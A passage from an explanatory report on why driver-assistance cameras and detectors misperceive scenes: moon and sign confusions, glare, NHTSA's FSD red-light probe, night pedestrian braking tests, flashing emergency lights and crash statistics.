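A distant signal covers only a few pixels, so growth in its apparent size is hard to measure. But a signal that looks as big as the moon must be close, and at highway speed it would widen from 13 to 14 pixels in a tenth of a second. It would also move up in the image and pass overhead about a second later. The moon does none of this, so the two could have been distinguished almost immediately by tracking.

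Duration is another clue, since American signals normally show a steady yellow for only three to six seconds. The screen displayed the light repeatedly, so the software may have kept dropping the false signal and detecting it again. If each detection started a new history, as in Uber's software at Tempe, the car would never have built up a record of a light that stayed yellow and never came closer.

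The most important of the four tests here is whether a better model would have avoided the error, and this geometry suggests it would have. The failure most likely had a learned cause, with an optical trigger when the air made the moon look yellow. Part of the failure could instead have a design cause, if engineers wrote the tracking rules and left out a check on whether a signal grows as the car approaches. Nobody outside Tesla can tell, because the company hasn't published the camera frames or said which parts of the software it trained.

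Engineers may also have chosen to tolerate some false signals. Business Insider argues that it is safer for a Tesla to recognise too many traffic lights than too few. This is reasonable at a junction, where missing a red light can kill someone, but less so on a highway, where a car that slows for no reason may be hit from behind. NHTSA found no collisions in its investigation of needless braking, although drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds.

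### Real signs in the wrong places

Business Insider describes several owners' videos of Teslas misreading other objects. In most of them, the camera seems to have captured the object accurately, but the system mistook it for something else.

One clip shows a Tesla misreading traffic lights that a truck was carrying. A detector that reports them as traffic lights is correct, but treating them as signals for the road is a mistake. Checking whether the lights appear to grow would help here too. They stay the same size while a car follows the truck at the same speed, whereas lights fixed to the road would appear larger as the car approached.

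A picture of a stop sign on a billboard is harder to rule out than the moon, because it grows as the car approaches, just as a real sign would. In April 2021 an owner noticed that his car always came to a full stop at the same spot in the middle of a road, and his video shows a billboard there with such a picture. Software may be able to detect the picture by its size, because an ordinary American stop sign is about 0.75 metres wide. If the billboard is 40 metres away and the printed sign spans 2.1 degrees, the sign is about 1.5 metres wide, twice the usual size. A life-size picture would pass that check, and the software would then have to use context, such as the edges of the billboard or the lack of a junction.

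Soon after Tesla introduced its traffic light and stop sign feature in April 2020, another car mistook a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. It began to slow on a 40 mph road and then carried on, presumably because the closer view corrected the error. Tesla fixed the problem with a software update. Because the camera stayed the same, the fix is the best evidence among these cases against an optical cause, unless Tesla programmed its cars to ignore signs at that location.

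### When glare hides a signal's colour

Some owners have reported that their cars mistook the sun for a red light. The sun looks about as wide as the moon and also reddens near the horizon, so the same confusion is possible. But the sun is bright enough to saturate a camera's pixels, which makes its disc appear white in the image. The software may then have inferred the colour from the edges of the disc or the sky around it. The cause remains undetermined without the camera frames.

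Glare can also hide the colour of a real signal. Suppose a red lens has a luminance of 5,000 cd/m² and a low sun beside it has 100 million. If reflections inside the camera's lens spread a ten-thousandth of the sun's luminance over the image of the signal, they add 10,000 to every lamp. The lit red lamp then measures 15,000 and the unlit green one 10,000. If the camera saturates at 8,000 in every colour channel, both lamps appear white. The system can't use the lamps' positions to tell which signal is showing, because all of them look lit.

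A failure to read that signal would have an optical cause, at least for that frame and camera. None of the videos Business Insider lists clearly shows such a failure. Even then, as with the crashes in sun glare, software that can't read the scene can still detect the glare and slow the car.

### Red lights under Full Self-Driving

A false signal usually delays a car by a few seconds and causes some alarm, but a missed red light can put it in front of cross traffic. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of such violations (PE25012) on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas equipped with FSD. The opening report, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

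The agency had 18 complaints and one media report of cars that did not stop properly for a red light, did not stay stopped, or displayed the wrong traffic signal. Six crash reports described a Tesla using FSD that entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries. Most of the other reports concerned cars that entered opposing lanes or went straight from a turn lane.

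By December the total had risen to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). This letter to Tesla lists violations at railroad crossings, which the opening report had already included in the investigation's scope.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company asked for more time. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand because searches for traffic-violation terms also returned many unrelated items. NHTSA eventually gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its accounts of the individual crashes. The agency's eight-month target for completing a preliminary evaluation passed in June. On 2 September, Sina's Chinese news report *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) described the case as still a preliminary evaluation,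 with about 80 reports and no recall. No public sign of a change has appeared since.

### Did the cars misread the lights?

NHTSA has not said whether the cars misread the red lights or read them correctly and drove on. The reports point in both directions.

According to NHTSA, the car seems to have stopped completely before entering the intersection in at least some of the incidents. A car that stops at a red light has probably detected it. Sina reports that investigators therefore suspected the system's decisions rather than its cameras, but NHTSA's opening report contains no such conclusion. The stop alone doesn't support it either, because the software's reading of the light could have changed while the car was waiting.

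One owner told NHTSA (2025) that a Model Y using FSD was waiting at a red light to turn left when it drove through, forcing cross traffic to brake hard. At many junctions, the signal for the lanes going straight turns green while the left-turn arrow stays red. Software could read that green light correctly but apply it to the wrong lane. This explanation is plausible if the owner used "cross traffic" to mean oncoming vehicles. It fails if the owner meant vehicles from the side road, because the signal for going straight was then probably red as well.

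Reuters' *U.S. probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles* (2025) reports a Houston driver's 2024 complaint that their car went through red lights and stopped at green ones. Errors in both directions suggest that the software misidentified the colour or used the wrong signal, because a planner that was too prone to running red lights would not also stop at green ones.

Low light or glare is unlikely to be the reason a car first in line at a red light misreads the signal, since the camera has many seconds to record a bright lamp from close by. A low sun directly behind the signal is one exception. The lamp may also be too high for one camera to see. With the heights used above, a signal 12 metres past the stop line is about 19 degrees above the camera, near the top of the hypothetical camera's view if it has 960 rows of pixels. A wider camera would still capture it.

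Several incidents at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, led NHTSA to say that the problem may be repeatable. Tesla has since taken action there, but NHTSA doesn't describe it. As at Mountain View, the repetition suggests a fixed cause, here perhaps an unusual arrangement of signals or a map error. If Tesla corrected a map entry, the repair would be little evidence of how well its cars read signals elsewhere.

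A car can also break the law when its perception is correct. According to Consumer Reports, Tesla once offered a "rolling stop" feature that let cars using FSD pass through four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. It worked only in clear visibility, on roads with speed limits below 30 mph, and when the car detected no other traffic, pedestrians or bicycles. These cars ran stop signs by design, and Tesla removed the feature in a 2022 recall. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that a Model 3 with driver assistance engaged ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Knowing that the system was on is not enough to tell whether it detected the sign.

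In its letter, NHTSA asks for the records that would distinguish these possibilities. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, of how the system classified each signal, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If the log shows that the system classified the signal as red but planned to proceed, the failure came after perception. If it shows green, the software misread the signal or chose the wrong one, and investigators would need the images to tell whether the cause was optical or learned.

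### What a driver's video leaves out

One owner told NHTSA that dashcam footage confirmed that FSD failed to recognise a red light. Footage can show that the light was red and that the car moved, but not how the software classified the light. A video of the car's screen is better evidence of that, because it records at least some of the system's output. But the screen can also mislead if a single network turns images directly into a path, since the car may then steer and brake without using the objects displayed.

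A video of a failure rarely shows the pedals, so a viewer can't tell whether the car sped up by itself or the driver pressed the accelerator. It may not show the software version either, and a failure filmed in one version may be gone in the next.

A genuine video of the moon displayed as a traffic light proves that the software can make that mistake. Videos can also prompt an official inquiry. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency began reviewing a petition in October 2026 that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones, and the petitioner's evidence was three links to videos. In this review, NHTSA will decide only whether to grant the petition.

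Video clips can't show how often a failure happens, because drivers seldom post uneventful trips. Suppose a million Teslas drive under a low full moon one evening. If one car in 100,000 misreads the moon and every affected driver posts a video, ten clips appear. If one car in 100 misreads it and one affected driver in 1,000 posts, ten clips also appear, although the failure is 1,000 times more common.

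Complaints have the same weakness. In its investigation of needless braking, NHTSA received 1,182 complaints, while Tesla had 25,731 reports. The agency also noticed that complaints coincided with media coverage, a recall and the opening of the investigation. Burger King offered a free Whopper to any Tesla owner whose car stopped at its sign by mistake, which gave people a reason to report that specific failure.

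A few complaints mention the uneventful part of a drive. A Florida owner whose car was first in line at a red light when the trouble began told NHTSA (2025) that FSD had performed well for 98 percent of a trip of about two hours, but this is one person's impression of one trip. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the total monthly miles driven with FSD engaged, which would be a much better basis for calculating a failure rate. A count of the red lights the cars encountered would be better still, because a hundred miles of highway may not include any.

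The public may never see those figures or the logs. In the investigation of crashes in poor visibility, Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version is available.

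## Controlled tests and crash statistics on light and detection

Complaints, videos and crash reports describe events in which several conditions varied at once. The Ford in San Antonio, for example, approached a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. On a closed track, as in NHTSA's tests after Williston, testers choose the conditions and can repeat the same approach with only one of them changed.

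Changing the light identifies a trigger for a failure, but changing the object's appearance can reveal more about the cause. Suppose a car brakes for a figure in black but drives on after testers add a few bright strips to the same clothes. A shortage of light is then a poor explanation, because the camera still receives the light from the black cloth. Researchers can also test for a learned cause directly by keeping the images fixed and changing the model.

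### Pedestrian braking in the dark

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports Jessica Cicchino's study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes. Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) that detects pedestrians had a 27 percent lower rate of pedestrian crashes than identical cars without it. Cicchino had lighting details for nearly 650 of the crashes. AEB cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32 percent in daylight and 33 percent under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads.

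The same study found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more. Unlit roads are often fast roads, so speed could explain part of the apparent effect of darkness. A track test can separate the two effects by keeping the speed the same.

IIHS drove eight small SUVs towards a dummy in full darkness on a covered track. Most did clearly worse than in daylight, especially with low beams. Only the Volkswagen Taos, which relied on radar alone, did about as well in the dark as in daylight, though its daylight results were the worst of the eight. The Toyota C-HR, which combines a camera with radar, beat every other car on low beams even when IIHS tested it with headlights rated poor, so better headlights were not enough to make the other cars' systems work as well. Fortune (2022) reported that in another IIHS night test that August, more than half of 23 cars failed to detect the dummy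 or slowed too late.

Newer cars are much better at avoiding pedestrians in the dark. The American motoring organisation AAA tested four models in 2019 and their successors in 2025, each at 25 mph on an unlit track with low beams, as an adult dummy crossed at walking pace. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the older cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs without a warning, while the newer ones avoided it in 12 of 20. The Toyota Camry avoided it in all five of its runs, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one. Manufacturers may have changed headlights, cameras and software between the two tests, so the results don't show which of these caused the improvement.

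The Model 3 did worse by day than at night. In all five daytime runs with ordinary clothing, it sounded a warning more than two seconds before the predicted impact but never applied the emergency brakes. In three runs, the electric motor's braking stopped the car short of the dummy after the tester released the accelerator. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 16 mph. A car that warns of a collision has detected something in its path, so an optical cause can't explain why it then failed to brake. The failure occurred between the warning and the braking, perhaps in a threshold that engineers had set.

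IIHS now also rates work vehicles for pedestrian crash avoidance. In October, IIHS (2026) found that marginal and poor ratings were common among the first cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups it tested, although two electric vans earned good ratings. None of these programmes was designed to test detection in fog or low sun, the conditions in NHTSA's Full Self-Driving case.

### Reflective clothing and three SUVs

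*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) varied both the light and the pedestrian's clothing. The testers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white. Lamps added 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk; federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

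The cars hit the dummy in 59 percent of 167 trials. The Forester hit it only once, while the Honda hit it in 84 percent of its trials and the Mazda in 88 percent. The table gives the Honda's and Mazda's average speed reductions in each condition, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100 percent would mean the car stopped completely in every trial.

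| Car and added road light | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | Not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | Not tested |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | Not tested |

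Each figure averages at most six trials, so small differences mean little. But neither car slowed for the dummy with reflective strips at any light level. The Honda also never slowed for the dummy in the reflective jacket, whereas the jacket helped the Mazda on the darker crosswalks.

### Why a brighter pedestrian might be missed

Reflective material of this kind sends light back towards its source instead of scattering it in all directions. If headlights put 10 lux on the dummy, black cloth that reflects 5 percent of the light would have a luminance of 0.16 cd/m². A strip that returns 10 cd/m² towards the camera for every lux it receives would have a luminance of 100 cd/m², more than 600 times that of the cloth. A camera that shortened its exposure to suit the strips would lose the cloth in noise and record only the strips, which would be an optical cause of failure.

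The Mazda's results make this less likely. On a crosswalk with 20 lux of added light, it slowed by 84 percent for the dummy in black but did not slow when the same clothes had strips. The strips cover little of the image, so they should barely affect a camera that sets its exposure for the whole scene. Flare at a ten-thousandth of the strip's luminance would also be too weak to hide the body, since it would add only 0.01 cd/m², a small fraction of the light from the cloth, although scattered light would be stronger right beside a strip. The camera probably still received the visual information it had needed to detect the dummy without strips.

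The results for white clothing also show that the amount of light from the pedestrian doesn't fully explain detection. White cloth that reflects 80 percent of the light sends the camera 16 times as much light as the black cloth does, yet at 20 lux the Mazda slowed far less for white than for black. Contrast may explain some of this, since a black figure can stand out as a silhouette against a lit road.

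A learned cause fits better. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated the strips as a "segmented form" instead of a complete human one. A model trained on few images of people dressed like this could easily mistake the strips for posts or markers. Engineers may have made the problem worse by tuning their systems to the one outfit that standard test dummies wear. The dummies in IIHS's ratings wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned the second-highest grade in the institute's night test.

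Design may have contributed too. Two of the three cars had radar, and strips on clothing should not hide a dummy from radar. If the Honda's radar registered something, its software presumably required the camera to confirm that it was a person before braking. Engineers might also have written software to filter out bright reflectors, which line many roads, but there is no public evidence that they did.

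Kidd and Spivey conclude that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. Their results make it more likely that the cause is mainly learned, but that is an inference from how the cars behaved. Running another model on the cameras' original images would be a much better test.

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent fabric, and Kidd and Spivey thought this might preserve the human outline. AAA tested such an outfit, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. By day, the Honda Accord avoided the dummy in every run, whatever the dummy wore. At night, the car responded in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothing and in none when it wore the outfit. The other three cars did as well or better with the outfit.

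Five runs is a small sample, and even if the clothing made no difference to the Accord, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs by chance one time in 12. The result is more convincing alongside IIHS's test of the CR-V, another Honda. Unlike a report on a single night crash, the tests also show that the problem arose from the combination of clothing and darkness, because the Accord's software could recognise a person in the same outfit by day.

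Reflective clothing still helps human drivers, and David Kidd told Streetsblog (2025) that governments should keep recommending it.

### Flashing lights and four detectors

Emergency vehicles carry reflective markings and also produce glare. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Ben-Gurion University, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine, tested whether flashing lights could help explain why Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. The researchers mounted red and blue lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on.

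They then ran four publicly available detectors on the frames: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. All four are neural networks that mark objects in an image and give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1. With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, they fluctuated, and for YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN they sometimes fell below 0.4. SSD gave the car a score of 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with the lights on.

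To check that the flashing caused the swings, the team analysed a longer recording from a dashcam with driver-assistance functions. The scores of all four detectors rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, the same rhythm that a light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded. Recordings from other cameras, including a phone, showed similar swings, so they can't be caused by a peculiarity of Tesla's camera.

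Detection depended on the colour and pattern of the lights. Faster R-CNN scored above 0.9 in about 90 percent of frames with blue lights, but below 0.4 in a fifth of frames with red and blue lights. The problem largely disappeared in daylight. For a Ford Fiesta with flashing lights, Faster R-CNN's lowest score fell from 0.95 in daylight to 0.59 in the dark. This is consistent with the emergency-scene crashes that happened after dark, but flashing lights are a poor explanation for the Culver City crash, which happened at 8:40 in the morning.

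The team added three tracking programs to Faster R-CNN, but none made up for the detections lost in the bad frames. One cycle of the lights lasts about 0.77 seconds, and a car at 70 mph travels 24 metres in that time. Engineers could make a tracker keep tracking a missing object for a full second, but it would then keep tracking false objects for just as long.

### What retraining recovered

Flare from the lights changed the colours of the car in the image, which is an optical effect. The team's attempt at a remedy helps to show whether the flare also removed too much information. They had few real images of emergency lights at night, so they added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night-time driving photographs and used these, along with daytime photographs, to retrain three detectors. They also built a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the flare before the detector receives the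 image. The table gives the average confidence on frames from YouTube videos of real emergency vehicles.

| Detector | Original | Retrained | Denoiser only | Retrained, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Retraining alone raised Faster R-CNN's average score on the same test images from 0.63 to 0.80, and the share of scores above 0.5 from 71 to 91 percent. Where the retrained model found a car that the original had missed, the image must already have contained the information needed to detect it, so the cause of the original failure was at least partly learned.

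The denoiser works from the same pixels and can't add information about the scene, so YOLOv3's rise to 0.71 with both changes is the same kind of evidence, provided that the denoiser doesn't insert cars that aren't there. SSD got worse with retraining alone, but this is only weak evidence of an optical cause because the artificial flashes may have been poor training data for it.

Confidence scores can also mislead, because the apparent effect of retraining depends on the threshold engineers choose. Retraining raised the share of YOLOv3's scores above 0.5 from 51 to 89 percent, but cut the share above 0.7 from 33 to 1 percent. A car that brakes at 0.5 would have gained many detections, while one that brakes at 0.7 would have lost nearly all of its detections.

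The team's measures don't include false alarms either. A model that had learned to report a car wherever it found a flash would have scored well on these videos. The team reduced that risk by placing the artificial flashes at random in the training images, often away from any car.

Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors and warn that their findings may not apply to those systems. They add that it is still unexplained why radar missed the parked vehicles in crashes where the Tesla had radar. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly when emergency lights were flashing. The study shows that such lights can trigger a partly learned failure in common detectors, but not that this happened in any particular crash.

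### More crashes at dawn and dusk?

Track tests show which failures can happen, and crash statistics might show whether they happen often. The best-known result comes from *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), which matched each of 548 crashes of automated test cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars. The matched crashes happened on the same type of road, at the same place or a similar one nearby, and at a similar time and day of the week. A regression model then compared each automated car's crash with its five matches.

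The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.55 to 10.79, and 1.99 for turning. Every car in the comparison had crashed, so the study can't give the risk of driving at dawn or dusk, although the abstract describes crashes of automated cars as occurring 5.25 times more frequently at those hours. If automated cars crashed half as often per mile as human-driven cars at dusk and a tenth as often in other light, and both drove similar hours, the odds ratio would be 5 even though the automated cars were safer at all times.

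The raw figures in Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement show the opposite. Only 14 of the 548 crashes (2.55 percent) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89 percent of all the human-driven ones. Matching and adjustment reversed the difference. That can be legitimate, for example if test cars seldom drove at those hours, but it makes the result depend heavily on the model. Matching by time of day already removes much of the variation in light. The model also adjusts for crash type and injury severity, both of which the light could have influenced.

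Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors may adapt too slowly to changing light, and that shadows and reflections may confuse them, but they had no sensor data to check this. The human drivers may also have had trouble with the light. In the wider data, the human-driven car hit the automated one in 252 of 319 rear-end crashes between the two types. If a driver facing a low sun hits a test car from behind, it counts as a dusk crash even if the test car detected everything correctly.

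The study's odds ratio for rain, 0.34, needs the same caution. The study attributes it to the cars' radar and other sensors, but companies may also have kept test cars off the road in the rain. It also acknowledges that crash rates can't be compared directly because the two groups' mileage is so unequal. IIHS has since reported that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people, but an overall rate can't show how they perform in specific lighting conditions.

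### Counting disengagements

California also requires companies to report disengagements, the occasions when a test car's software gives up control or its test driver takes over. An early study, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, attributed 56 percent of them to system failures, 27 percent to the driver's own decision and 10 percent to the road. It also covered 12 crashes and found the automated car at fault in only one, in which it had wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way.

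Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64 percent of disengagements to the machine-learning system in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018). That category includes bad decisions as well as bad perception, and the companies' descriptions were often only a few words long, so the figure does not settle whether perception failures are mainly learned. A report that the car failed to detect a traffic light would be counted under machine learning even if glare had erased the light from the image.

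Newer work mostly studies the circumstances of crashes. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) uses California's crash reports to study what makes a crash severe, and data from driverless taxis in China to study emergency braking. It lists adverse environments among the risk factors. Categories like this can point to a trigger but can't distinguish an optical cause from a learned one.

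Disengagement counts are an even poorer guide. Calculated from the counts in Abdel-Aty and Ding's supplement, the rate companies reported fell by a factor of 84, from 33.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018 to 0.4 in 2022. Over the same period, crashes rose from about 22 to 25 per million miles. If the cars had become 84 times better at perceiving the road, they should have crashed less, unless they had also moved to much harder roads. A simpler explanation is that companies changed which takeovers they reported, or that the mix of companies testing changed. One company that reports every small takeover can dominate a year's total.

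Comparisons with human drivers have similar problems. The supplement's figures for human drivers give a rate of about 0.55 crashes per million miles in 2018, a fortieth of the rate for test cars. But the human figures include only crashes that killed or injured someone, and nobody was hurt in 66 percent of the 548 test-car crashes. The test-car total may also include crashes while a person was driving, whereas the mileage covers only automated driving.

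### Slow tests and fast crashes

Both the laboratory work and the crash investigations show that software can fail on images that contain enough information. Retraining revealed this in Faster R-CNN, and the Ford in Philadelphia reported no vehicle ahead while its camera was recording one. The evidence from tests and crashes differs on how much darkness matters. The 2019 cars failed in every night run on AAA's track, but the records from Tempe and the two Ford crashes point strongly to rules that engineers had written.

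Part of the difference comes from which scenarios the testers chose. These braking systems are meant to handle a pedestrian crossing in front of a car travelling at 25 mph, so the failures can't be attributed to testing the systems outside their intended scope.

The dawn-and-dusk result also fits poorly with the recalls of driverless cars with lidar, none of which lists glare or darkness as a cause. If low light often caused perception failures in such cars, some of the recall filings would probably mention it. The conflict is mild, however, because recalls cover only defects that a company has reported, and the dawn-and-dusk result is based on only 14 crashes.

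Low-speed tests may understate optical causes of failure on fast roads. A car at 72 mph has to detect a pedestrian just over eight times farther away than one at 25 mph. At that distance, the pedestrian receives only about a seventieth as much light from the headlights and covers about a seventieth as many pixels, so the total light the camera collects from the pedestrian falls by a factor of nearly 5,000. A camera and model that work perfectly in a 25 mph test could still fail at highway speed because too little light arrives in time.
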